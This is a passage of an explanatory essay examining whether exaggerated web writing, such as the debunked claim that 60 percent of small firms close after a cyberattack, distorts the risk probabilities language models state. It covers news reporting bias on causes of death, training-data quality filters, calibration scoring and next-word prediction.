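# Does alarmist web writing distort the risk levels that language models state?

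## The claim and what would test it

A large language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, learns to write by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Much of that collection comes from the public web, where writing about hacking, data theft and new technology often exaggerates the danger. People now ask these models how likely bad things are, and a model that learned from exaggerated text might overstate the risk.

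The owner of a small accounting firm might ask a chatbot how likely a business of that size is to close after a cyberattack. An answer easily found on the web is that 60 percent close within six months. In 2026, MSP Success reported in *The phony 60% cyberattack statistic refuses to die* that it had found the figure on the home pages of companies that sell IT services. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, which is usually credited with the figure, wrote in its *Statement Regarding Incorrect Small Business Statistic* that the number did not come from its research and that it could not verify the source.

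Better numbers exist, though none settles the owner's question. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), counted 310,000 American private-sector establishments that closed for good in the second quarter of 2025, out of about 9.5 million it tracks. That is roughly 3 percent a quarter, or between 6 and 7 percent over six months, from all causes. The count covers workplaces of every size, whether or not they were attacked, so it gives a sense of scale but cannot refute the 60 percent figure. A survey of 1,006 small-business decision-makers comes closer. Dark Reading reported in *10% of Small Businesses Breached Shut Down in 2019* that a tenth of the firms attacked that year shut down as a result. This figure may be too low, because pollsters have trouble reaching the owners of firms that no longer exist.

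If the chatbot answers "60 percent within six months", it is natural to suspect the influence of alarmist web writing. An answer of "perhaps 35 percent" with no citation also looks too high, but nothing in it shows where the number came from.

### How web text gets into a model

Commercial developers seldom publish what goes into their models. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) is a useful exception, a family of six models that a university institute in Abu Dhabi released with the training data and saved copies from every stage of training.

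The first and largest stage is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal settings to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant.

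Most web text enters at this stage. The K2 Team ran quality classifiers over 7.75 billion web documents to decide which pages would enter the training corpus. In the team's preferred recipe, 36.8 percent of the tokens were web text, including rewrites and question-and-answer pairs derived from web pages; most of the finished models used about four percentage points less. The rest of the tokens were code, mathematics and other material, much of it written by other language models. Those models had also learned from the web, so a distortion could enter through their text too. The team left most of this machine-written text unchecked, reasoning that a wrong token among thousands of sound ones is ordinary noise. That is plausible for scattered mistakes, but an exaggeration that many pages repeat would not average out in the same way.

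Midtraining comes next. It repeats the same exercise on a smaller, more selective set of text, about 1.9 trillion tokens for the largest K2-Horizon model. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has had no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and posttraining, typically one that mixes specialised and general text. Developers can raise the share of one sort of text at this stage, which is called upsampling, or lower it. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an Apple model whose developers gave low-quality web pages less weight during midtraining. The share of any skewed web text in the training can therefore change before developers teach the model to chat.

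Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers give the model example answers to imitate, or reward answers that people prefer or that score well on automatic checks. This stage makes little direct use of raw web pages, but rewarding cautious answers might raise a model's risk estimates even without any alarmist articles.

### What counts as alarmist

Alarmist content is writing that presents a danger as more likely or worse than the available evidence supports, often to win attention or sales. It is similar to what political scientists call "threat inflation", a term Brito and Watkins (2011) use in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, a critique of American cybersecurity policy. They take the term from Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, who defined it as attempts by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". The definition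 used for web text leaves out elites and intent, because a model receives only the text, and sincere and cynical exaggeration can read the same.

A text can be alarmist without containing a false statement. Brito and Watkins discuss a 2008 commission report which noted that outsiders probed the Defense Department's computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. They compare a probe to trying a doorknob to see whether it is unlocked. The count may be accurate, but it is not evidence of a break-in, and a fact-checker who looked only at the number would have approved it.

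Frightening news is often accurate. Bloomberg Government's *Cybersecurity Breaches Are Increasing Business Insolvency Risks* describes how the company National Public Data went bankrupt while facing lost business, class actions and regulatory investigations after a breach. An article would be alarmist if it used this case to suggest that most breached firms go bankrupt.

Promotional writing also exaggerates, but it exaggerates what the product can do. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes the philosopher Adriana Placani's account of hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". Alarmist writing sometimes repeats this exaggeration. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) uses Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on the hype about a technology and feeds it. The critic accepts the sales pitch about what a system can do and then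 warns of the consequences. A model that overstates the danger of some technology may therefore have been influenced by advertising as well as by alarmist articles, and a study that counts only gloomy articles would miss the advertising's influence.

A high risk estimate is not necessarily wrong. Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply to Brito and Watkins, argues that quantitative proof is hard to find in cybersecurity, but that there have been enough incidents to leave little doubt that the threat is severe. It compares waiting for numbers to demanding a public count of foreign spies before funding the CIA. The reply has a point, because where records are thin, whether an estimate is "more than the evidence supports" is partly a judgement, and researchers who label pages as alarmist bring their own views of the danger to the task. A model's 70 percent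 risk estimate is wrong only if it conflicts with outcomes or, where those are unavailable, with the best-informed opinion.

### Numbers, descriptions and quoted figures

Skewed text could affect a model's answers in several ways. It could raise the stated probability, which is the number a model gives when asked how likely something is. It could change how the model describes a threat, including which dangers it mentions first, how vividly it describes them, and whether it presents the worst case as typical. It could also lead the model to repeat a particular figure found online, including an invented statistic, meaning one that no identifiable study or dataset supports.

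A chatbot could quote the 60 percent figure and then, when pressed for its own estimate, give 15 percent. The words and numbers a model uses for the same likelihood can also disagree. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank probability words in much the same order as people do but assign them inflated values. A researcher who saw only the inflated numbers might blame alarming web pages for an error that comes partly from translating words into percentages.

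A model has internal probabilities for its next token, and it can separately write "I am 80 percent sure." Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that either can be accurate while the other is not. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that stated confidence is just more generated text, which reflects how people express confidence and not how often they are right. If that is correct, skewed writing may distort stated risk numbers as much as any other text a model generates. However, this is an argument about how models work, not a test of how they answer questions about risk.

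### Scoring a stated probability

The base rate is how often an event happens in a given group. If 20 of every 100 attacked firms close within six months, the base rate is 20 percent. The rate will differ depending on whether the group is all attacked firms, small ones, or small ones that lost their data.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 30 percent, about 30 percent happen. The Brier score puts a number on accuracy, as the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

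Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. Suppose five small firms suffer attacks, and someone asks of each whether it will close within six months. Four stay open and one closes, so the observed rate is 20 percent. Here are five ways of answering the five questions:

| Forecast for each of the four that stay open | Forecast for the one that closes | Average forecast minus observed rate | Brier score |
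|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | +40 points | 0.32 |
| 40% | 40% | +20 points | 0.20 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0% | 0% | −20 points | 0.20 |
| 10% | 60% | 0 | 0.04 |

In the first row, each of the four surviving firms adds 0.6² = 0.36 and the closed one adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The total is 1.60, which averages to 0.32 over the five firms. Stating the base rate for every firm halves the score. Distinguishing the firm that closes from the others, as in the last row, lowers it much further.

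The forecasters in the second and fourth rows get the same Brier score, even though one overstates the danger by 20 points and the other understates it by 20, because squaring removes the sign. A study that reports only Brier scores can therefore show that a model forecasts badly. To show that the model errs toward alarm, the study also has to report whether the model's stated risks are above or below the observed rate. It also needs far more than the five questions used here, because one more closure would double the observed rate.

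Developers rarely publish such numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### From web page to answer

For alarmist writing to distort the risks that models state, five things have to be true, and they call for different kinds of study.

| Step | What has to be true | What can test it |
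|---|---|---|
| 1 | The text is skewed | Comparing the number of articles per event (the coverage rate) with records of how often events happen |
| 2 | The skew survives filtering | Running a quality filter over a labelled set of pages and measuring the alarmist share before and after |
| 3 | The model absorbs the skew | Training models that differ only in how much of this text they receive, then questioning the base models |
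| 4 | The skew survives post-training | Giving those same models identical post-training and questioning them again |
| 5 | The skew shows in answers | Asking finished models ordinary questions and comparing the replies with outcomes, records or experts |

Step 1 is the easiest to believe because of reporting bias, which is people's tendency to write about unusual events more often than their frequency warrants. Step 5 is the easiest to study because it requires only access to a finished model. Researchers do have to turn off web search, because a chatbot that looks things up while answering can find the 60 percent figure regardless of what was in its training data.

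Steps 3 and 4 take the most computing to test, and *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test them properly. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and varied only the text about AI systems, by filtering it out, leaving it alone, or adding synthetic documents that made up about 1 percent of the training tokens. They gave every version the same post-training and tested the models before and after it. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of high-end chip time, which helps explain why such experiments are scarce. The tests recorded which action a model chose in a made-up scenario but didn't ask it how likely anything was, so the study's design is more useful than its results for the question of stated risk.

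Without experiments of this kind, a model's errors are not enough to establish what caused them. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence by sampling many answers to the same question and counting how often each meaning came up. They found that base models were well calibrated on question answering, but that post-training with rewards systematically broke this calibration, as did having the model reason step by step before answering. They explain the base models' calibration as a result of pretraining, which corrects errors in confidence that are easy to fix. For example, a model that is 70 percent confident where it is right 60 percent of the time could predict text better by lowering its confidence, so training pushes it to do that. The study used questions with known answers, such as trivia and school mathematics, and forecasts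 about cyberattacks may behave differently. Still, post-training alone could explain why a finished model puts a risk at 35 percent when the recorded rate is 10 percent.

Three results would strengthen the case that alarmist web writing distorts the risk levels models state. The base model would already overstate the risk before post-training. The overstatement would be larger for dangers that get heavy alarmist coverage than for equally common ones that get little. And it would shrink if developers removed that coverage from the training data and kept everything else the same. Anyone can check for the first result by asking saved copies of *K2-Horizon* from successive training stages the same question, although its developers mixed chat-style material into midtraining, which makes it harder to separate the text predictor from the assistant. Even a clear result would show only that the overstatement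 began in pretraining. Attributing it to alarmist pages in particular requires the third test, which involves retraining the model without them.

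## What the training text contains and what quality filters remove

Web text can raise the risks a model states only if it overstates danger and the pages that do so are not removed by the software that selects training data. Researchers have measured overstatement best for causes of death, because they can compare the number of articles about each cause with a reliable count from death records.

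### Deaths in the news

In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic published the classic comparison of newspaper coverage of deaths with mortality statistics. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (Casolino, 2020) explains that they took six months of two American newspapers from 1975, counted the reports of deaths and the deaths in them, and measured the printed area. According to a passage that Seenthis' *Charting Death* reproduces, diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide did, yet the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases together. Homicide therefore got roughly 3,000 times as many articles per death. The homicide articles also tended to be more than twice as long, and a language model learns from every word, so the gap in its training text is nearer 6,000 to one.

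Calvin Isch, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, later repeated the exercise with software. He searched 823,406 articles published by major American outlets between 1999 and 2020 for 14 causes of death, according to Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death*. Isch's *Death in the news* reports one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. Per death, terrorism received more than 11,000 times as much coverage as heart disease. Changes in deaths over time accounted for only about 2 percent of the changes in coverage. Isch also scored the language of the articles from −10 (negative) to 10 (positive) and found that writing about sensational risks was more negative and threatening, while articles on chronic illness were closer to neutral.

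Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares American deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with the articles that mentioned those causes in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer made up 56 percent of the deaths and got 7 percent of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times. The terrorism ratio rests on 16 deaths and would swing widely from year to year, so its exact value means little. The three outlets have different politics but had nearly the same mix of coverage, which is more informative than the exact ratio.

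This is a clear case of reporting bias. Editors run a murder report because it is new. Our World in Data points out that nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a headline about those deaths would be the same each day.

It is less certain than it once seemed that such coverage distorts people's own estimates. Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, in *Judged frequency of lethal events*, found systematic errors in how people judge the frequency of causes of death, and listed disproportionate exposure as one possible source. Becker (2024) describes a Technical University of Munich study which found that deaths among people's acquaintances affect their estimates more than media attention does. That is reassuring about newspaper readers, but it is little evidence about language models, which have no personal acquaintances to offset the coverage in their training text.

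### Severity and place

News coverage also differs between events of the same kind. In *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched 42 million articles in English, Spanish and French for reports of 188 natural disasters and 282 terrorist attacks from the first half of 2020. Their software selected articles that appeared within seven days of an event and contained suitable keywords, then used a language model to check whether each one discussed the event. This left 27,441 articles. The median event had 13 articles in English, but the mean was about 40 because a few events had far more, including one with 2,405.

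News coverage of a disaster was most strongly linked to the number of deaths and the wealth of the affected country. Trade between the reporting country and the affected one was also associated with more coverage. Cai and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a disaster in Africa may need 40 times the death toll of one in Eastern Europe to get equal time on American television news. However, their results suggest that national income explains the gap better than geography.

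If deadlier events get more articles, news coverage overrepresents severe disasters. A model trained on that coverage could then describe severe cases as typical, even if none of the articles exaggerate. The sample probably understates this effect for terrorism because it includes only attacks that caused more than ten casualties or were among the three worst in their country.

Text can also understate danger. Casolino searched about 42 million entries in the archives of the New York Times and three Italian newspapers for words such as "killed" and "suicide". Incidents with few deaths got fewer articles the farther they happened from the newspaper's home country. Casolino estimates that Italian papers left out about 75 percent of domestic deaths and suicides during the world wars and the Fascist period. A model trained only on Italian papers from those years would learn that Italy was unusually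 safe.

### Is writing about technology gloomy?

*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined one part of web writing about artificial intelligence, the discussion of language models in health, and found that its tone was generally positive and became more so over time. Theיstudy collected 62,783 items from news sites, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit, dated from December 2022 to December 2024, and kept the 21,773 that were relevant. When writers mentioned risks, they mostly reduced them to poor-quality information, and risks got little attention on TikTok and Reddit.

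Writing about health lends itself to optimism because much of it describes tools that might help patients. Articles about job losses or autonomous weapons could well be more negative. But Zhou and colleagues also review earlier research on new technologies, including nanotechnology, and report that the media have tended to emphasise benefits more than risks, although the balance later shifted for some technologies. If models absorb the tone of their training text, they could therefore either overstate or understate risks when answering questions about technology. A model might overstate the chance of a terrorist attack and understate the chance that a medical chatbot gives harmful advice.

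Many of the people who write about cyberattacks sell protection from them, which gives them an incentive to exaggerate the threat. Brito and Watkins argue that the field does inflate its threats, but they draw on particular reports and speeches and do not measure the tone of a representative sample. A coverage rate would also be harder to calculate for cyberattacks than for deaths, because every death is recorded on a certificate, while a firm that pays an extortionist may tell nobody.

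### How much of the web is news

The newspaper studies would matter most if models were trained mainly on newspapers. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to check this with WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. The team had a large language model label a sample of pages, trained small classifiers to imitate those labels, and applied the classifiers to a corpus of 200 billion tokens. The text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that supplies most open training corpora. It had gone through basic cleaning but no quality classifier.

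News articles made up 9.0 percent of that corpus, and news from organisations another 3.4 percent. Personal blogs were the largest format at 22.9 percent, followed by product pages at 11.5 percent. By topic, Software accounted for 2.7 percent, Hardware for 2.1 percent, and Crime & Law for 3.1 percent. There is no category for security, and an article about a data breach might fall under any of those three or Finance & Business, so these figures don't show the share of security writing, though they suggest it is small.

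Health made up 6.5 percent of the corpus, about twice as much as Crime & Law. These topics do not match causes of death exactly, since a page about vitamins counts as Health. Still, the web contains a great deal of writing about illness that newspapers do not print, such as hospital and health agency pages about ordinary heart disease. The 3,000-to-one imbalance in the 1975 newspapers is therefore a poor guide to the balance between disease and murder in a model's training text. There may be no similar body of writing to offset reports of cyberattacks, because few people write about a week in which nobody broke into a firm's computers.

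### From web page to training corpus

A quality filter is a series of steps. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents these steps unusually well for FineWeb, a corpus that the company Hugging Face built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots.

The team first extracted the main text of each page, leaving out menus and other clutter. It then used a blocklist of web addresses to remove adult sites, a language detector to keep only English text, and a set of rules to remove pages with too much repetition. About 36 trillion tokens remained.

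Next came deduplication, the removal of near-copies. The software breaks each page into overlapping sequences of five words and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. It treats two pages as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If *s* is the number of five-word sequences that appear in both pages, divided by the number that appear in either, the chance of a match is

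1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

For *s* = 0.75 this is 77 percent, and for *s* = 0.5 it is 5 percent. The method therefore catches a press release that a hundred sites have copied. But if two security companies repeat the "60 percent close within six months" figure in their own words, their pages share hardly any five-word sequences, so deduplication keeps both.

Even exact copies can remain, because the team removed duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots. A page that stayed online for years could therefore enter the corpus many times. The team had tried removing duplicates across snapshots too, which cut the corpus to 4 trillion tokens but hardly improved the models trained on it. In one snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that this stricter method kept was worse than the nine tenths it removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords.

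The last set of rules dealt with layout and dropped pages where 12 percent or fewer of the lines ended in punctuation, at least 10 percent of the characters were in repeated lines, or at least 67 percent of the lines were shorter than 30 characters. In tests, these three rules together removed about 22 percent of the tokens. FineWeb ended up with 15 trillion tokens. No step up to this point had assessed what any page claimed.

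### What the classifiers reward

Classifiers remove much more text. To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They prompted it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge to keep it from favouring research abstracts. They then trained a small model to predict those ratings, ran it over all of FineWeb, and kept pages that scored 3 or more. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, around 9 percent of FineWeb. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a threshold of 2 would keep 5.4 trillion.

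Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, filtered web pages for the DCLM corpus with a simple classifier that works from single words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, drawn from OpenHermes 2.5 (a collection of instructions and answers) and from posts that readers had voted highly on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The other half were ordinary web pages. The filter kept the tenth of the web pages that most resembled the good examples, so it favours text that sounds like a clear answer to a question.

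Wettig and colleagues applied both classifiers to their 200-billion-token corpus and kept roughly the top 15 percent each time. The mix of pages changed considerably:

| Format | Before | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
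| Nonfiction writing | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| News from organisations | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

Both filters cut the share of news articles, where researchers have documented the skew toward dramatic deaths. FineWeb-Edu also more than doubled the share of Health pages, to 14.3 percent, and reduced Crime & Law to 2.2 percent. It probably makes the corpus more balanced on the risks that newspapers distort most.

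However, alarmist writing about security can take forms other than news. Filtering would probably reduce the share of sales pages along with other product pages. But the same company might also publish a calm guide called "What is ransomware?", with definitions, headings and the 60 percent figure in its second paragraph. That guide would have the form of a knowledge article, and FineWeb-Edu more than quadrupled that format's share.

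In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested whether style alone can get a page past a quality filter. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. Average scores rose on all three classifiers they tried, including FineWeb-Edu's, where the average went from 1.19 to 1.49. Between 5 and 7 percent of the documents, depending on the classifier, moved from rejection to acceptance. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined.

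The two researchers acknowledge that the rewriting model may sometimes have changed more than the style, so the percentages are approximate. The problem came partly from the ratings that the classifiers were trained to imitate. On 100 documents selected for large score changes, human raters using the same instructions gave scores averaging 0.77 points lower than the language model's.

These designs remain in use. *IMU-1* (2026), a small model, takes web text from DCLM, filters it again with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and raises the threshold from 2.75 to 3.2 for its second stage of training. *MiniCPM4* (2025) trains its filter on highly rated web pages, textbook-style material and the same two sources as DCLM. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) uses a translation of FineWeb's rating instructions. Exaggeration in well-organised prose would therefore have much the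 same advantage in many corpora, and one filter's errors may not cancel another's.

### Whether any filter checks for truth

The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) lists factual inaccuracies among the kinds of low-quality data that carry over into a model's answers. Yet it finds that newer measures of quality focus mainly on how useful text is for training. One measure it cites scores a corpus by how much its documents must be padded or cut to fit the training format.

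One exception is a group of methods, mentioned by Wettig and colleagues, that ask a language model to rate documents for qualities such as factuality. Such a model could catch a page that says Paris is in Germany. It would be less likely to catch the 60 percent figure, which may have appeared on hundreds of pages in its own training text without ever being contradicted. It would also have to recognise pages that exaggerate using only true statements.

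The small classifiers that do the bulk filtering use even less information. FineWeb-Edu's classifier relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into numbers for scoring. That model reads at most 512 tokens, about a page, so a dubious number later in a threat report may never affect the score. DCLM's classifier scores text by its words and word pairs, so "60 percent of small businesses" gets almost the same score as "6 percent of small businesses".

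Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give a mathematical account of what such classifiers measure. Suppose a classifier learns to tell a small set of good documents from the general web. If it does this perfectly, and sees equal numbers of each, the score it gives to a document *x* is

score(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where *p_good(x)* is how probable the document is among the good examples and *p_web(x)* how probable it is on the general web. A page scores highly when it resembles the good examples and differs from ordinary web pages. Accuracy affects the score only if accurate pages use different language from inaccurate ones. The team trained models on data selected this way and concluded that the "quality" in question is close to similarity of style or subject.

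### A worked illustration

These filters do not target alarmist text, so they change its share of the training data only if it passes at a different rate from other text. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

In a hypothetical corpus of one million pages, 10,000 (1 percent) are alarmist. A filter passes 20 percent of the alarmist pages, because many are fluent and instructive, and 10 percent of the rest. That leaves 2,000 alarmist pages and 99,000 others. Although the filter removed 80 percent of the alarmist pages, their share nearly doubled, to 1.98 percent (2,000 / 101,000). The share matters more than the count because developers usually decide how many tokens to train on and then draw them from the pages that passed.

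If the alarmist pages pass at only 5 percent, their share falls to about 0.5 percent. In general, with a starting share *a* and a ratio *r* between the two pass rates, the new share is

a × r / (a × r + 1 − a)

Stricter filtering can widen the gap. Suppose quality scores follow a bell curve of the same width for both groups, and the curve for alarmist pages sits slightly higher, by just enough to produce the 20 and 10 percent above. Moving the threshold then gives:

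| Other pages that pass | Alarmist pages that pass | Alarmist share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 3% | 2.9% |

The measured changes by format suggest that a filter's effect on the share of alarmist pages depends heavily on their format. If alarmist pages start at 1 percent of the text, FineWeb-Edu filtering would raise their share to about 4 percent if it changes as it does for knowledge articles. Their share would fall to 0.7 percent if they follow the pattern for news, or 0.4 percent if they follow the pattern for product pages. Researchers could find out which is closest by labeling a sample of pages as alarmist or not and running it through a real filter. The experiment would cost little because it requires no model training.

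### How strictly to filter

Developers have good reason to filter strictly, because it can raise models' test scores. Li and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the top 20, 15 or 10 percent of pages, as ranked by a quality filter. The models' average scores on 22 tasks were 38.7, 39.8 and 41.0 respectively, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, rose from 24.2 to 29.2 percent. Penedo and colleagues report that their educational filter raised MMLU accuracy from 33 to 37 percent, and accuracy on a test of school science questions from 46 to 57 percent.

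Such tests measure textbook knowledge, and a model can get better at them while its estimates of everyday risks get worse. Wettig and colleagues found that both filters made models worse at predicting ordinary web text, and that the choice of subjects and formats accounted for much of the filters' benefit. When they copied FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics and formats but chose pages at random within each, they recovered 84 percent of its average gain. For DCLM the figure was 35 percent, so more of that classifier's benefit comes from which pages it picks within a category. A developer could not tell from the benchmarks that alarmist guides had become more common.

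Developers also tend to tighten filters as training goes on. *IMU-1* uses stricter filters in its second stage, and Li and colleagues used a stricter threshold near the end of their largest run. If polished exaggeration passes filters more easily, its share would be highest in the text used last in training.

A filter could judge pages by where they come from instead of how they read. Li and colleagues tried a crude version of this with PageRank, which scores pages by the links that lead to them. A smaller model scored 26.1 with only the top 20 percent of pages by PageRank, compared with 27.5 without this selection and 30.2 with the classifier they adopted. PageRank measures popularity, which is a weak stand-in for reliability, and the 60 percent figure was itself popular. Still, the result gives developers little reason to pursue filtering by source.

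### Labelling the source

Developers can also keep doubtful pages and use metadata conditioning, which attaches information about the source to each training document. Wettig and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues saw performance improve in 2025 when they trained models with such labels.

With such labels, a model could learn that security vendors tend to write "60 percent" and that statistical agencies write a much lower figure. It would not learn from the labels alone which figure is more reliable, because training rewards it for predicting what each source writes, and the best prediction for a vendor's page is the vendor's number. The labels help only if the model answers users' questions about the risk as the more careful source would. Post-training might teach it to do that, or a developer could attach a trusted source's label to the user's question.

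A model may manage some of this sorting without labels. WebOrganizer's classifiers use both a page's text and its web address. When Wettig and colleagues withheld the address, accuracy at identifying the format of pages labelled with high confidence fell only from 91.8 to 88.9 percent. The wording of a press release or a forum thread is mostly enough to identify its format, and a large model presumably picks up the same cues. But these cues indicate only the kind of page, and a vendor's guide written like an encyclopedia entry would have the cues of an encyclopedia. To test whether source labels help models estimate risk, researchers would have to train two models on the same pages, one with labels and one without, and ask both how likely a small firm is to close after an attack.

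## How frequent mention could become a high probability

Even a filtered corpus mentions some dangers far more often than they happen. This affects a model's risk estimates only if the model treats how often people write about a danger as a sign of how often it happens. Pretraining encourages that, at least in its next-word predictions.

### What next-word prediction learns

People tend to leave out what their readers already know, and this is a major cause of reporting bias. The philosopher Paul Grice described the habit as a norm of cooperative conversation. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that text is less likely to give the colour of an object that has one typical colour than of an object that comes in several. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the example of a photo caption, which is more likely to read "at the game today!" than to state that 37 people are standing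 behind a field.

Next-word prediction reproduces such habits. Suppose a corpus contains 100 reports about firms that suffered a cyberattack, and 60 of them go on to say that the firm closed. If the model gives "closed" a probability of *q*, its average training loss on those reports is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

The expression is lowest at *q* = 0.6 and does not include the real closure rate. If only 10 percent of attacked firms close, but journalists ignore most of the survivors, 0.6 is still the best prediction of the text.

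However, this probability is for the next word of a news report. When a user asks for a percentage, the closest examples in the corpus are passages that state one, and few murder reports give the yearly risk of being murdered. It is therefore unclear how much skewed reporting of events affects the probabilities that models state, and most experiments on reporting bias have measured only word probabilities.

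### Murder, breathing and parking tickets

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) had three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, fill in the blank in phrases such as "The person is ___". They compared the models' scores for 20 actions with how often each action appears in a large Google corpus, and with estimates from published statistics of how often it happens in an American's lifetime.

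An American takes about 660 million breaths in a lifetime, and about one death in 229 is a murder. Yet murder appeared 8.5 times as often as breathing in the corpus. BERT scored murder 2.5 times as high as breathing, GPT-2 4.6 times and RoBERTa 9.7 times. The comparison is rough, because the count for murder included the word "killed". Over all 20 actions, the models' scores were further from real life than the raw word counts were. The models had learned some things that people rarely write down, but they also exaggerated some rare, newsworthy events more than the corpus did.

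Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, used pairs of sentences that differ only in who does what to whom, and tested which sentence five base models rated as more probable. In 128 pairs, one version usually described something impossible, such as "The laptop bought the teacher". The models rated the sensible version higher in 96 percent of these pairs on average, and people did in all of them. In another 129 pairs, the odd version was merely unlikely, such as "The boy tutored the nanny". The models' average fell to 78 percent, compared with 95 percent for people.

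Kauf and colleagues offer reporting bias as one explanation. People write about unlikely events because they are unusual, so training text contains many examples of them, but almost nobody writes about impossible events, such as a laptop buying a teacher. The study did not test this by changing the training text, and grammar could also explain the result. The verb "buy" nearly always has a living subject, which a model can learn without knowing how often anything happens. The models' scores also depended heavily on word choice, often changing considerably when near-synonyms replaced the words of a sentence, while people's ratings hardly changed.

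A newer test suggests that shared subject matter can outweigh plausibility. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of base models on pairs such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and the same sentence ending in "brake". Only the explorer could conceivably write a parking ticket, but brakes have more to do with cars. Every model gave the impossible ending a higher probability in at least half of the 154 English pairs. The team also tested a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters at many points in their training, and none did better than chance on these pairs at any point.

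Similarly, a model might give the word "bankruptcy" a high probability in an article about a data breach because it fits the subject, even if few breached firms go bankrupt. But Michaelov and colleagues did not test sentences like that or ask any model for a percentage.

The evidence on whether larger models overcome reporting bias is mixed. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large ones, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, could overcome some of the bias that smaller ones amplify. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* found that, for models that handle both images and text, more data, larger models and more languages did not by themselves produce skills such as counting, which captions rarely require. Training on annotations that people had written to supply the missing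 information did help.

These results may be compatible. A large enough model can learn the colour of a banana from a few written mentions, but hardly anyone writes down how many people are in a photograph. If that explains the difference, models should estimate the risk of dying from heart disease, which health agencies publish, more accurately than the share of small firms that survive a cyberattack.

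### A simple model of the distortion

A short formula with invented numbers illustrates how large the effect could be. Nobody has fitted it to the risk levels that language models state.

Suppose a common event happens 1,000 times and gets one article for every 10 cases, while a rare event happens 10 times and gets 100 articles per case. The common event then has 100 articles and the rare one has 1,000. The rare event makes up about 1 percent of the cases but about 91 percent of the articles.

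The calculation is easier with odds, which are the number of rare cases divided by the number of common ones:

odds in text = true odds × ratio of coverage rates

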